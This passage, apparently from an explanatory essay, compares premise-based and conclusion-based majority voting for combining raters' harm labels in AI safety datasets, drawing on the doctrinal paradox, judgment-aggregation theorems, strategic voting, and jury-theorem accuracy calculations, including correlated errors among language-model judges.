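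The procedure also suits systems with one classifier per category, because a majority vote on each criterion supplies the label that category's classifier needs. The same is true of reward schemes that score a response rule by rule before combining the scores. The 14-classifier penalty that Ji and colleagues tested in 2023 is an early example.

Several recent projects, including *ECHO* and *Polistemics*, take a separate vote on each criterion. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* does this on the largest scale, with a dataset of 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election. Three language models rated the full dataset, while humans labeled only a sample of 1,000 posts. The models answered true or false for each of five categories: conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The majority answer became the label in each category.

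Of the posts, 60% ended up with at least one label. If a developer counted every post with any label as harmful, the harmful share would also be 60%. If the developer instead worked out each model's own verdict first and then took the majority, the share would be the same or higher. The two methods could differ because a post can fit more than one category. A post claiming that officials secretly shredded ballots might count as conspiracy because it alleges a plot, as speculation because nobody has verified it, or as sensationalism because it is alarming. If each of the three models chose a different one of these categories, the post would have no label, although every model found something wrong with it. This is less likely because the models could choose several categories for the same post.

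People often use conclusion-based aggregation without noticing, because it needs no special procedure. A project uses it when it asks raters only whether an item is safe and takes the majority answer, or when it takes a majority of the raters' derived verdicts in DICES.

### Overruling every rater

In the five-rater table, the vote on the criteria overrules four people. Such a vote can also overrule every rater, as it did with the three raters in the opening section. Each flagged a different criterion, so all three said "unsafe" while every criterion lost by two to one. Nehring (2005) studied this case in detail in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, which says that a group should choose an option that all its members prefer.

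In Nehring's example, a court may award damages only if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused damage by that negligence. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these conditions. All three would deny damages, but each condition has the support of two judges, so the court would award damages if it voted on the conditions separately.

With only two criteria and an odd number of raters, voting on each criterion can't overturn a unanimous verdict that an item is harmful. If every rater flags hate or danger, at least half must have flagged the same one, and with an odd number that means more than half. An even number of raters can tie on both criteria. If two of four raters flag only hate and the other two flag only danger, a developer who counts ties as "no" will label the item "safe" even though all four judged it harmful.

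With three or more criteria, a developer can prevent the reversal by lowering the number of votes each criterion needs. Nehring shows that under "any criterion suffices" the thresholds must add up to no more than 100% of the panel. With three criteria, the developer could accept each one if at least a third of the raters flag it. If all three failed, fewer than a third of the raters would have flagged each one, so at least one rater must have flagged nothing, and the raters couldn't have unanimously judged the item harmful. The thresholds needn't be equal, so a project could require 20% for "dangerous" and 40% for each of the other two.

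In the five-rater table, a third of the panel is 1.67 raters, so two flags are enough and the label changes to "unsafe". But if two of five raters find a joke hateful and nobody flags anything else, the lower threshold also makes the joke "unsafe", even though three of the five called it safe. With 14 criteria, the common threshold drops to one fourteenth, so on any panel of up to 14 people a single rater can flag any category, which is the oligarchy "flag if any rater flags" again.

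Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, proved a related result about when a separate vote on each criterion is compatible with respecting unanimous verdicts. Their theorems cover the three-criterion harm rule. Suppose a procedure gives complete and consistent answers, applies the same standard to every criterion and its denial, never rejects a flag because more raters support it, and never overrules a unanimous panel. It must then copy one fixed rater's answers on all the criteria. Lower thresholds avoid this result because they make a flag easier to establish than a denial.

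Some linking rules don't allow even that solution. Suppose the rule is "unsafe if at least two of four criteria are met". Rater A flags the first and second criteria, Rater B the first and third, and Rater C the first and fourth. All three raters reach the verdict "unsafe", but only the first criterion has a majority, so voting on each criterion gives the label "safe". Nehring proved that no choice of thresholds can fix this. For any rule of the form "at least *L* of *K* criteria", with *K* at least 4 and *L* strictly between 1 and *K*, every procedure that decides each criterion separately will sometimes overrule a unanimous verdict, unless it is a dictatorship.

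A more complicated rule isn't always worse, however. With an odd panel, majority voting on the criteria never overturns a unanimous verdict under the rule "at least two of three". The same is true of "unsafe if the post is hateful, or if it contains a threat that is both credible and aimed at a real person". If everyone says "unsafe" and a majority denies hatred, that same majority must have found the threat both credible and aimed at a real person, so both criteria pass. The earlier theorems allowed only a dictatorship for this rule because they also required the verdict to depend only on the raters' votes on the verdict itself. Premise-based aggregation drops that requirement.

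Giving specialists the final say on their own category makes the problem worse. Suppose a hate-speech expert decides whether replies are hateful and a doctor decides whether they are dangerous. The hate-speech expert thinks one reply is dangerous but not hateful, while the doctor thinks it is hateful but not dangerous. Each expert decides "no" on their own category, so the label is "safe", even though both consider the reply unsafe. This can happen with only two criteria. Nehring adds that merely giving experts more weight on their own subjects often leads to the same conflict.

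Whether it is wrong to overrule a unanimous panel depends on why its verdict should count. Nehring argues that the Pareto principle, which requires following a unanimous verdict, is compelling when the members decide in their own interest but weak when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. On this view, a unanimous verdict from users rating replies to their own questions should carry a lot of weight. Crowdworkers who apply a company's harm policy on behalf of strangers are more like judges, so their unanimity should carry less.

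Nehring points out that if the judges know one another's opinions, the court can't defend the reversal by claiming to know more than its members do. But harm raters usually work alone, so the rater who flagged hatred doesn't know that two others read the same text and saw none. The rater might withdraw the flag on learning this, and voting on the criteria in effect makes that correction for the rater. If the criterion is a matter of taste or values, though, the rater may have nothing to correct.

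### Splitting and merging categories

The premise-based label also depends on how finely the developer divides the criteria. Suppose the project in the five-rater table had asked about a single category, "bad advice", defined as "dangerous or false". Raters 2, 3 and 4 would each have flagged it, and those three votes out of five would have changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe". The raters' opinions of the reply would have been the same, and their vote on the verdict would still have been four to one.

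Under "any criterion suffices", merging two categories can only turn "safe" into "unsafe", because the merged category gets at least as many votes as either of the old ones, as with the broad categories in DICES. Splitting a category can only turn "unsafe" into "safe", provided that raters who flagged the whole also flag at least one of its parts. When all the criteria must hold, these directions reverse. Fewer raters will accept "a credible threat against a real person" than will accept either half of it, so merging the halves can turn "unsafe" into "safe".

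If the developer keeps merging categories, only "harmful in any way" is left, and a vote on that category is a vote on the overall verdict. Conclusion-based aggregation is therefore premise-based aggregation with a single category. A project that votes on two broad categories is much closer to this than one that votes on 14 narrow ones. Two developers who both take a majority vote on each criterion may therefore label the same judgments differently.

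Projects often make these decisions early, for reasons unrelated to voting. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* combined labels from earlier studies into broader ones before any rating began. "Inflammatory rhetoric" and "derogatory speech and defamation" became "hate speech", while "hoaxes" and "false political claims" became "speculation", meaning unverified claims. Suppose one of three models had called an insult inflammatory, another had called it derogatory, and the third had accepted neither label. Each label would have lost two to one in separate votes, but the merged label "hate speech" would have won two to one.

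An auditor with the raters' full answers can test for this by merging the pairs of categories that raters most often confuse and counting how many labels change. If many labels depend on whether "harassment" and "hate" are separate categories, the dataset reflects a choice of wording as well as the raters' judgments.

### Criteria that depend on one another

A vote on the criteria can guarantee consistent results only if the criteria can't produce a contradiction. By Dietrich and Mongin's test, premise-based majority voting with an odd number of raters is consistent if every minimal inconsistent set made up only of criteria has at most two members.

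A project can fail this test by adding a category that combines two others. Suppose the form asks whether a post is hateful, whether it contains a threat, and whether it is a "hateful threat", which the instructions define as a hateful post that contains a threat.

| | Hateful | Threat | Hateful threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater B | yes | no | no |
| Rater C | no | yes | no |
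| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This repeats the contract case within the list of criteria. The post is still unsafe under "any criterion suffices", so someone who checks only the final label won't notice the contradiction. But a classifier for hateful threats would learn from this post that a text can be hateful and threatening without being a hateful threat. If the platform penalizes hateful threats more harshly, the contradiction also determines which penalty the poster gets.

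The solution is to vote only on criteria that raters can answer independently and to compute the combined ones from the results. Here the project would vote on "hateful" and "threat" and then record "hateful threat" as "yes". As before, the drawback is that the group accepts something two of its three members deny.

### When the vote on the verdict comes first

Conclusion-based aggregation avoids most of these difficulties. It never overrules a majority on the verdict, and redividing the categories doesn't change the label as long as the same raters flag something. But the group may have no shared reason for its label. In the five-rater table, four raters think the reply is unsafe, but no criterion has more than two votes. The developer could give the criterion with the most flags as the reason, but "hateful" and "false" tie, and a majority of the panel rejects each.

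Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), connect voting on the overall verdict with a minimal liberal view of collective decisions, in which people need to agree only on what to do and can keep their reasons private. A verdict without agreed reasons may be enough for a filter that silently hides the worst replies, but it is less useful for a model that must explain its refusals.

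A developer might use both methods, taking the majority verdict as the overall label and the majority on each criterion as the category labels, and then train one model on all of these labels. For the reply in the table, the labels would be "not hateful", "not dangerous", "not false" and "unsafe". What the model learns from them depends on how it produces its answers.

A model with a separate output for each label can fit all four. It will then tend to reproduce the contradiction in the labels by flagging similar replies as unsafe without flagging any category.

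If it instead computes the overall answer from the categories, it can't fit all the labels. Suppose it gives the three criteria probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* and treats them as independent. The probability that none applies is

*s* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*),

and the probability of "unsafe" is 1 − *s*. A common training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct label. The three "no" labels together cost −log *s*, and the "unsafe" label costs −log(1 − *s*). The total is lowest when *s* is 1/2, so on items like this one training pushes the model towards a 50% probability of "unsafe". If the overall label counts twice as much as each category label, the figure rises to two thirds.

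The penalty depends only on *s*, so these labels don't show which criterion is likely to apply. The model could give "hateful" a probability of 50% and the others zero, or give each of the three about 21%. Other training items will also affect the result, but items like this one add only uncertainty, even though four of the five raters were sure the reply was unsafe.

A third design lets the model learn the linking rule from the labels. Dietrich and Mongin describe a similar procedure in which a court votes on the two issues and on liability, then infers its view of the law from the results. In the contract case, a majority accepts each issue, but a majority also denies liability, so the court must reject the legal doctrine that all its judges accept. Similarly, a model trained on enough contradictory items could learn a linking rule that no rater used.

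These calculations concern single items, and the damage to a trained model would depend on how many such items the dataset contains. A developer can avoid the problem by deriving the overall label from the category majorities, or by training on the majority verdict without the category labels.

### Raters who want a particular label

So far we have assumed that the raters answer honestly. Dietrich and List asked when raters would have a reason not to. They distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a result, which depends only on the procedure, from the incentive to do so, which also depends on what people want.

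Under premise-based aggregation, three raters in the five-rater table can each change the label from "safe" to "unsafe" by lying about one criterion. Rater 3 thinks the reply is dangerous but not hateful. If Rater 3 flags it as hateful anyway, "hateful" gets a third vote and the label becomes "unsafe". Rater 4 can do the same, and Rater 1 can get the same result by dishonestly flagging the reply as "false". In a vote on the verdict, none of the three would gain by lying, because their honest votes are already "unsafe".

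Whether raters would lie depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List call people "outcome-oriented" if they want only the group's verdict to match their own, and "reason-oriented" if they want only the group's answers on the criteria to match theirs. An outcome-oriented Rater 3 has a reason to add the false flag, but a reason-oriented one does not, because the flag would make the group call the reply hateful when Rater 3 believes it isn't. Dietrich and List proved that honesty is always a best strategy for reason-oriented people when the group votes on the criteria. When the group votes only on the verdict, honesty is a best strategy for both kinds of people.

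They also found that if everyone is outcome-oriented, the two procedures can be expected to give the same verdict. Under the harm rule, for example, a rater who wants "unsafe" never makes that label less likely by flagging every criterion, and the same is true of a rater who wants "safe" and flags none. If all five raters in the table vote this way, each criterion gets four votes and the label is "unsafe" by four to one, as in a direct vote.

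The verdict is the same, but the category labels no longer reflect what the raters believe. Four of five raters have called the reply hateful, dangerous and false, while at most two of them believe any one of these things. A developer who chose premise-based aggregation to get labels for category classifiers would find those labels unusable. An auditor can look for raters who nearly always flag either everything or nothing, though a few items really will be bad in every respect.

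Endriss and colleagues showed that working out how to manipulate a premise-based vote is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They warn against relying on such results for protection in practice. When meeting any one criterion is enough for an "unsafe" verdict, manipulation requires no calculation, because a rater who wants that verdict can tick every box.

How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A crowdworker paid by the item may not care about the label or the reasons for it, but people who expect the resulting model to affect them may care a lot, especially if the subject is political. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* reports that human annotators' backgrounds, including political ideology, shaped how they labelled election posts. This isn't evidence of manipulation, because honest people with different politics would also label the posts differently.

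Neither procedure helps if raters want a label they believe is false. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who accepts that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to say so, because that answer will raise the company's taxes. Similarly, if a chatbot's reply criticizes a rater's employer, the rater could call the reply unsafe whether the project asks about the verdict or the reasons.

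### If the dataset stores only one label

A developer might object that the paradox doesn't affect a pipeline that keeps only one label per item, because a single "safe" label has nothing to contradict. On this view, the paradox is a problem for courts, which publish their reasoning, but not for training data.

The stored data are consistent because the developer has discarded everything that could conflict with the label. The reply in the five-rater table is still "safe" if the software takes the column majorities first and "unsafe" if it takes the rows first, and the model will learn from whichever label the developer stored. Dietrich and Mongin note that for legal scholars the paradox always meant a conflict between two methods of decision. Storing one label does not resolve that conflict.

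Over a whole dataset, the two methods teach a model to treat disputed faults differently. Suppose 40% of raters find one reply hateful and nobody objects to anything else in it. Another 40% 'hateful' rating goes to a second reply, which a different 40% of raters find dangerous. Voting on the criteria labels both replies safe, because neither fault has a majority. Voting on the verdict labels the first safe and the second unsafe, because 80% of raters find some fault with the second. A model trained on verdicts therefore learns that several disputed faults can add up to an unsafe reply, while one trained on the criteria learns to consider each fault separately and ignore any that most raters don't see.

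The objection is stronger when the raters answered only one question, because the developer then has no answers on the individual criteria from which to compute a second label. But the developer still chose a procedure when designing the form, since asking only for the verdict commits the project to conclusion-based aggregation. If the form had asked three questions instead, the same people might have produced a different label for the same reply.

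### Shared reasons or a shared verdict

Philosophers have argued about which procedure a group should prefer. Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) uses an example with the same form as the harm rule. The employees who own a company agree to introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that their colleagues are doing their share of the work. One employee expects only the first benefit, another only the second, and a third neither. In a private ballot on the clock itself, the clock wins two to one. If the chair of a meeting instead takes a show of hands on each benefit, the employees reject each one two to one, so they don't introduce the clock.

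Pettit describes this as a choice about where to apply the discipline of reason. In the ballot, each employee reasons consistently, but the group's views may be inconsistent. The meeting makes the group's views consistent, but may produce a decision that most members reject. Drawing on republican political theory, Pettit argues that a democratic group should impose reason at the collective level where it can. Moen says in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that a group whose judgments are inconsistent can't give a reason for its decision.

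For harm labels, this argument is strongest when the label affects someone who is entitled to an explanation. If a platform removes a post as hateful, its author can reply that it isn't hateful, and a reviewer can check. If the only explanation is that most raters objected to something, the author can't tell what to dispute. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a LessWrong post summarizing Pettit's argument, lists award panels, juries and expert policy bodies among the groups that need consistent reasons, because their task is to assess a case on its merits. A moderation team that applies a published policy has a similar task.

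One commenter on that post defends the majority's verdict in the contract case, seeing no reason to set aside the view of the two judges out of three who think there was no breach. If the group rounds the votes on each issue to "true" or "false" and draws conclusions from the rounded values, almost none of its members may share the resulting line of reasoning, because "it's a different majority every time". In the five-rater table, Raters 3, 4 and 5 deny that the reply is hateful, everyone except Rater 3 denies that it is dangerous, and Raters 1, 3 and 5 deny that it is false. Only Rater 5 belongs to all three majorities, so only Rater 5 accepts the group's whole case for "safe".

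The commenter adds that the two judges who reject the claim may not disagree about anything important. One says the defendant's act wasn't what the contract prohibited, and the other says the contract didn't prohibit what the defendant did. Harm raters can differ in the same way. If the fasting advice in the reply is dangerous because it is false, Raters 3 and 4 may have objected to the same sentence but ticked different boxes, and a vote on the criteria would count them as disagreeing.

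A reply in the same discussion points out that some groups have to vote on the criteria. The managers of a trust, for instance, might vote separately on whether a proposal fits the letter of the founder's instructions and whether it fits their spirit, to show that they have checked both. The commenter answers that the managers chose this procedure themselves, so it still needs a justification. The same is true of a labelling project. A developer might vote on the criteria because its pipeline has one classifier per category, but that doesn't show that the resulting overall label is right.

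The case for having collective reasons behind a label is much weaker if nobody will ever ask for them. A developer who overrules four of five raters then needs another justification, such as evidence that votes on the criteria are more often correct than votes on the overall verdict. If people can appeal against a label, it seems reasonable to accept some verdicts that most raters reject in return for reasons that a reviewer can check.

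Dietrich and Mongin report that Kornhauser and Sager preferred a third option for courts, in which the judges vote on which method to use. Raters who never meet can't easily do that, so the developer has to decide. Because the developer can also see what each method would produce, it is best to choose the method before looking at the labels. Otherwise, the developer could pick whichever method gives the more convenient answer.

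## Which procedure is more accurate when there is a right answer

If every item really is safe or unsafe and the raters are trying to find out which, a developer can compare the two procedures by how often each gives the correct label. Under the rule "unsafe if any criterion is met", voting on the criteria correctly clears more harmless items but misses more harmful ones than voting on the verdict. Which procedure is more accurate over a whole dataset depends on how common harm is and what kinds of mistakes raters make.

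### Condorcet's jury theorem

The comparison starts from another result that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half but below 1, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

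With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that at least two of three people do something that each does with probability *x*:

*m*(*x*) = *x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*).

If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7%, and a majority of 11 92.2%.

The theorem covers only one question. *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), extends it to two, using the example of a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that each voter is equally accurate on both questions and that a mistake on one doesn't affect the other. Their results also apply to the harm rule if we swap yes and no.

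### Three raters who are right 70% of the time

When a reply is neither hateful nor dangerous, voting on the criteria gives the correct label if the majority is right about both, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.784, or 61.5%. A single rater says "safe" only if they answer both questions correctly, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. A majority vote on the raters' verdicts is therefore correct with probability *m*(0.49), or 48.5%, slightly less often than a single rater.

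When the reply is hateful but not dangerous, voting on the criteria fails only if the majority misses the hate and correctly finds no danger, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.216 × 0.784, or 83.1%. A single rater wrongly says "safe" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the majority verdict is correct with probability *m*(0.79), or 88.6%. The same reasoning applies to a reply that is both hateful and dangerous.

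| The reply is | Voting on the criteria | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | *m*(*p*)² = 61.5% | *m*(*p*²) = 48.5% |
| harmful on one criterion | 1 − *m*(*p*)(1 − *m*(*p*)) = 83.1% | *m*(1 − *p*(1 − *p*)) = 88.6% |
| harmful on both | 1 − (1 − *m*(*p*))² = 95.3% | *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = 97.7% |

The two procedures disagree only when the raters split three ways as in the original harm table, where voting on the criteria gave "safe" and voting on the verdict gave "unsafe". The gap in each row is therefore the probability of that split: 13.0% for harmless replies, 5.6% for replies harmful on one criterion and 2.4% for those harmful on both. According to List, the political scientist Bernard Grofman found the same asymmetry in 1985. When any one condition is enough to make a claim true, separate votes on the conditions are more accurate if the claim is false, but not if it is true.

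### How common harm is and what mistakes cost

When the three raters split in this way, the better procedure is the one whose label is more likely to be true. If each rater is right 70% of the time, this split is 7/3 times as likely on a harmless reply as on one that is harmful on a single criterion. So if no reply is harmful on both criteria, voting on the criteria gives more correct labels as long as fewer than 70% of replies are harmful. This threshold equals the raters' accuracy. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Aureli Alabert and Mercè Farré proved that with three voters, the weight on the two kinds of error at which the better procedure changes always equals the voters' accuracy.

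Most datasets contain less harm than that, but missing a harmful reply may be worse than mislabelling a harmless one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, each on a single criterion. Switching from votes on the criteria to votes on the verdict would catch about six more harmful replies, but it would also wrongly label another 117 harmless ones "unsafe". The switch is worthwhile only if missing a harmful reply is more than 21 times as bad as mislabelling a harmless one. If half the replies were harmful, it would need to be only 2.3 times as bad.

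More generally, let

*R* = (share harmful × cost of missing one) / (share harmless × cost of a false alarm).

Voting on the verdict is better when *R* is above a threshold that rises with the raters' accuracy and the size of the panel. The next table gives this threshold for replies that are harmful on at most one criterion. The figures for 11 raters come from Alabert and Farré's calculations.

| Each rater's accuracy | 3 raters | 11 raters |
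|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 11 |
| 90% | 9 | 64 |

If the two errors matter equally and half the replies are harmful, *R* is 1, and voting on the criteria is the better procedure in every cell. Alabert and Farré proved that this holds for any odd panel of at least three raters and any accuracy above 50%. They also tested a compromise. Applied to harm labels, it labels a reply "safe" only if the raters who flag nothing outnumber those who flag hate and also those who flag danger. With three or five raters, this gives the same labels as voting on the verdict. With 11 raters who are right 75% of the time, it is the best of the three procedures when *R* is between about 7 and 55.

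The calculation changes slightly when some replies are harmful on both criteria. Suppose hate and danger each occur in half the replies, independently of each other. After a three-way split, each criterion has two votes against it and one for it, so each is 70% likely to be absent. But the chance that both are absent is only 49%, so "unsafe" is slightly more likely to be right. Over all replies, voting on the verdict is right 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for voting on each criterion. For the harm rule, Bovens and Rabinowicz's more general comparison likewise implies that voting on the verdict does best with small panels, less accurate raters and a high share of harmful items.

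### Larger panels and longer checklists

Adding raters widens the gap between the two procedures on harmless replies. With 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time on each criterion, voting on the criteria correctly clears 85.0% of harmless replies, compared with 47.3% for voting on the verdict. For replies that are harmful on one criterion, voting on the criteria gives the right label 92.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% for voting on the verdict.

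List calculated how accurate each procedure becomes as the panel grows without limit. If raters are right more than half the time on each criterion, voting on the criteria approaches perfect accuracy on every kind of reply. Voting on the verdict does so faster on harmful replies, but does so on harmless ones only if each rater's accuracy on each criterion is above √0.5, or about 70.7%. Below that, a typical rater wrongly flags more than half of harmless replies, so a very large panel voting on the verdict will wrongly flag almost all of them.

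The requirement is stricter for longer checklists, because a rater has to answer every question correctly to clear a harmless item. With *k* criteria, accuracy on each must exceed the *k*th root of one half. For BeaverTails's 14 categories, that is 95.2%. In the earlier example, raters had a 5% chance of flagging each of 14 categories. If all those flags are mistakes, three raters will clear a harmless item 90% of the time if they vote category by category, but only 48% of the time if they vote on the verdict.

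More accurate raters help more than extra ones. By Alabert and Farré's figures, when raters vote on two criteria, correctly labeling 95% of harmless replies as harmless takes 95 raters if each is right 60% of the time, 23 at 70%, nine at 80% and five at 90%.

### Correct labels with incorrect reasons

A panel can reach the right label by mistake. Suppose a reply is hateful but not dangerous, and the majority misses the hate but wrongly sees danger. The label "unsafe" is correct, but a classifier for dangerous content will wrongly learn that the reply is dangerous. Bovens and Rabinowicz also compared how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. A vote on the criteria meets this standard when the majority is right on every criterion, and a vote on the verdict meets it when most voters are each right on every criterion.

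Voting on the criteria is always at least as good as voting on the verdict at getting the right answer for the right reasons. If most raters are right about both hate and danger, then most are right about hate and most are right about danger. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities may consist of different people. If three raters are right about each criterion 70% of the time, voting on the criteria is right for the right reasons 61.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for voting on the verdict. These figures are the same whether or not the reply is harmful.

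This measure matters for a project that trains one classifier per category or tells users why it removed a post. For a filter with a single output, only the label matters. Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention the view that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable method. Someone who accepts that view could prefer voting on the verdict wherever it gives more correct labels, even if many voters reach those labels for mistaken reasons.

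### Raters who miss more than they invent

The calculations so far assume that raters are as likely to flag something harmless as to miss something harmful, but in practice the two rates may be very different. Suppose each rater wrongly flags an absent criterion only 5% of the time but misses a real one 40% of the time. With three such raters, the contradictory split occurs on 1.2% of harmless replies and 2.6% of those harmful on one criterion. Voting on the verdict then gives more correct labels once more than 32% of replies are harmful, compared with 70% before. If only 10% are harmful, voting on the verdict is still better when missing harm is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

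When raters are reluctant to flag harm, separate flags from two of them are stronger evidence of it. The crowd raters in DICES may have been reluctant in this way, because they called conversations "safe" that the experts called "unsafe" much more often than the reverse. If the experts were right and not just stricter, the crowd's errors were mostly missed harm, which would favor voting on the verdict.

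Differences in skill between raters matter less. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time about hate and 60% about danger, another is the reverse, and a third is right 60% of the time about both. Average accuracy on each criterion is still 70%. Voting on the criteria clears 63% of harmless replies and voting on the verdict clears 47%, close to the earlier result. Of replies that are only hateful, voting on the criteria flags 84% and voting on the verdict flags 89%.

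A developer can estimate these rates by mixing in items with undisputed answers and counting each rater's false flags and misses on each criterion. The estimates will probably be too favorable, because the undisputed items are easier than those on which the procedures disagree.

### Mistakes that go together

A rater's answers on the two criteria may also be related. In List's limiting case, anyone who is right about one is right about the other. On a harmless reply, each rater then flags both or neither. A general impression that the reply is nasty, for example, could lead a rater to tick every box. In this case, three raters give the correct label 78.4% of the time under either procedure. To allow for partial dependence, Alabert and Farré suggest measuring a voter's accuracy on the first question, then their accuracy on the second separately for cases where the first answer was right and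 where it was wrong.

Dependence between raters is more serious because it weakens the jury theorem itself. Dietrich and List call the independence assumption unrealistic, since people may share evidence, talk to each other or work in the same conditions. They also reject the assumption that people are always more likely to be right than wrong, because some evidence is misleading. Their revised theorem requires only that people tend to be competent, meaning that accuracy any given distance above one half is at least as likely as accuracy the same distance below it. Larger groups are still more accurate on average under this theorem, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%.

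Irony could limit the accuracy of even a very large panel. Suppose each rater is right about hate with probability 0.7 on four fifths of posts, but only 0.3 on the rest, which are ironic posts that raters take literally. A very large panel will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the ironic posts, so its accuracy will approach 80%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of dependence in a panel of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In the main tests, the models judged how two pieces of text were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets and took the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth was estimated as

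effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, *φ* was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. If new judges were equally correlated, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72% of those items, compared with the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges with the same error patterns. On the other two datasets, its accuracy was 14 and 7.6 percentage points below the prediction. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items; fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Giving the more accurate models more weight helped little, and the best single model roughly matched or beat the panel on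 every dataset.

These figures give projects that use panels of models, as *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* did, reason for caution, but they don't show how much human raters' mistakes depend on one another. Kohli estimated that people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, as if raters were interchangeable, so the estimate can't show whether the same people keep making the same mistakes. People on a real panel may share a background or misread the same instruction, as some DICES raters did when they judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Kohli's study also defined the truth by a human majority, so a misunderstanding shared by most people would have counted as correct.

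A correlation between raters on single questions also does not show which way of voting is better. Suppose that on 39% of replies, chosen at random, all three raters give identical answers to every question, and that they answer independently on the rest. The procedures can then disagree only on the remaining 61%. The gap between them on harmless replies shrinks from 13 points to 8, and the gap on harmful ones shrinks in the same proportion, so the break-even share of harmful replies remains 70%. Other kinds of dependence could change that share. For example, a certain phrase might mislead raters about hate but not about danger, so that their shared errors affect only one question.

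### Whether harm judgments have a right answer

These figures all apply only if there is a correct label. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some settings the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they add that people who lose a vote often think the group made a mistake, even if they accept its authority to decide, and that this makes sense only if there is a right answer independent of the vote.

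There is often a right answer to whether something is "dangerous" or "false", but it is harder to say whether there is one for "hateful". In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) contrast two approaches to labelling. The older approach assumes a single true label and treats disagreement among annotators as noise to reduce, while the newer one, perspectivism, treats disagreement as information. Fleisig and colleagues argue that a true label may not exist, either because the instructions leave the question open or because reasonable people who fully understand the question still disagree.

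They also warn against confusing two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but isn't necessarily prejudiced. If the text concerns the rater's own community, that rater may understand it better than the others do, and the average may reflect prejudice. The jury theorem offers no way to detect this. If most raters miss a coded insult, their accuracy on that item is below one half, and adding similar raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

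If raters are treated as measuring instruments, the developer can estimate how often each one flags harmless replies or misses harmful ones, decide how serious each kind of error is, and pick the procedure with the lower expected loss. Removing or down-weighting an inaccurate rater is then reasonable. If raters are treated as people entitled to disagree, "right 70% of the time" has no clear meaning, and the accuracy table gives no reason to prefer either procedure. The choice then depends on what the raters are entitled to decide. When the label is meant to record whether people find a reply acceptable, it should follow their verdicts, and it would be odd to tell two people who both object that the group found nothing objectionable.

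One vote per person can still be unfair. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people are not equally informed about a text or equally affected by what a model does with it, and that workers on labelling platforms don't represent most populations of interest. Under either procedure, the other raters can outvote a small group whom the text insults.

Many harm policies mix both kinds of question, so a developer might reasonably treat some criteria as measurements and others as matters for the people affected to decide. Raters with tested medical knowledge could decide whether advice is dangerous, and a panel that includes members of the targeted group could decide whether a remark is hateful. The linking rule would then combine the two answers. This is a form of voting on the criteria, and as already described for specialists, the result may contradict a verdict that everyone agrees on.

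People can also answer differently when asked for a verdict than when asked about the features behind it. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged either whether something had certain features or whether it broke a rule, such as a dress code, against those features. They were less likely to report a violation than to report the prohibited features. Harm raters may likewise acknowledge an insult but hesitate to call a reply "unsafe" if they expect someone to be punished. The figures in the accuracy table apply when every verdict follows from the rater's answers on the criteria. If a project asks for the verdict directly and raters hesitate in this way, voting on the verdict will catch less harm than the table shows.

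### What people prefer

If accuracy can't settle the matter, a developer might ask which procedure people consider acceptable. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon studied this for the doctrinal paradox in 2010. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017) summarizes his finding that laypeople lean towards the more conservative outcome when the decision would burden or punish someone.

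Which harm label is conservative can depend on how the label is used. If a platform suspends users over an "unsafe" label, the conservative label is "safe". When meeting any one criterion is enough to make content unsafe, voting on each criterion will produce "safe" more often than voting on the label directly. If the label is only used to train a chatbot to avoid certain replies, nobody is punished, and some people would consider "unsafe" the cautious choice.

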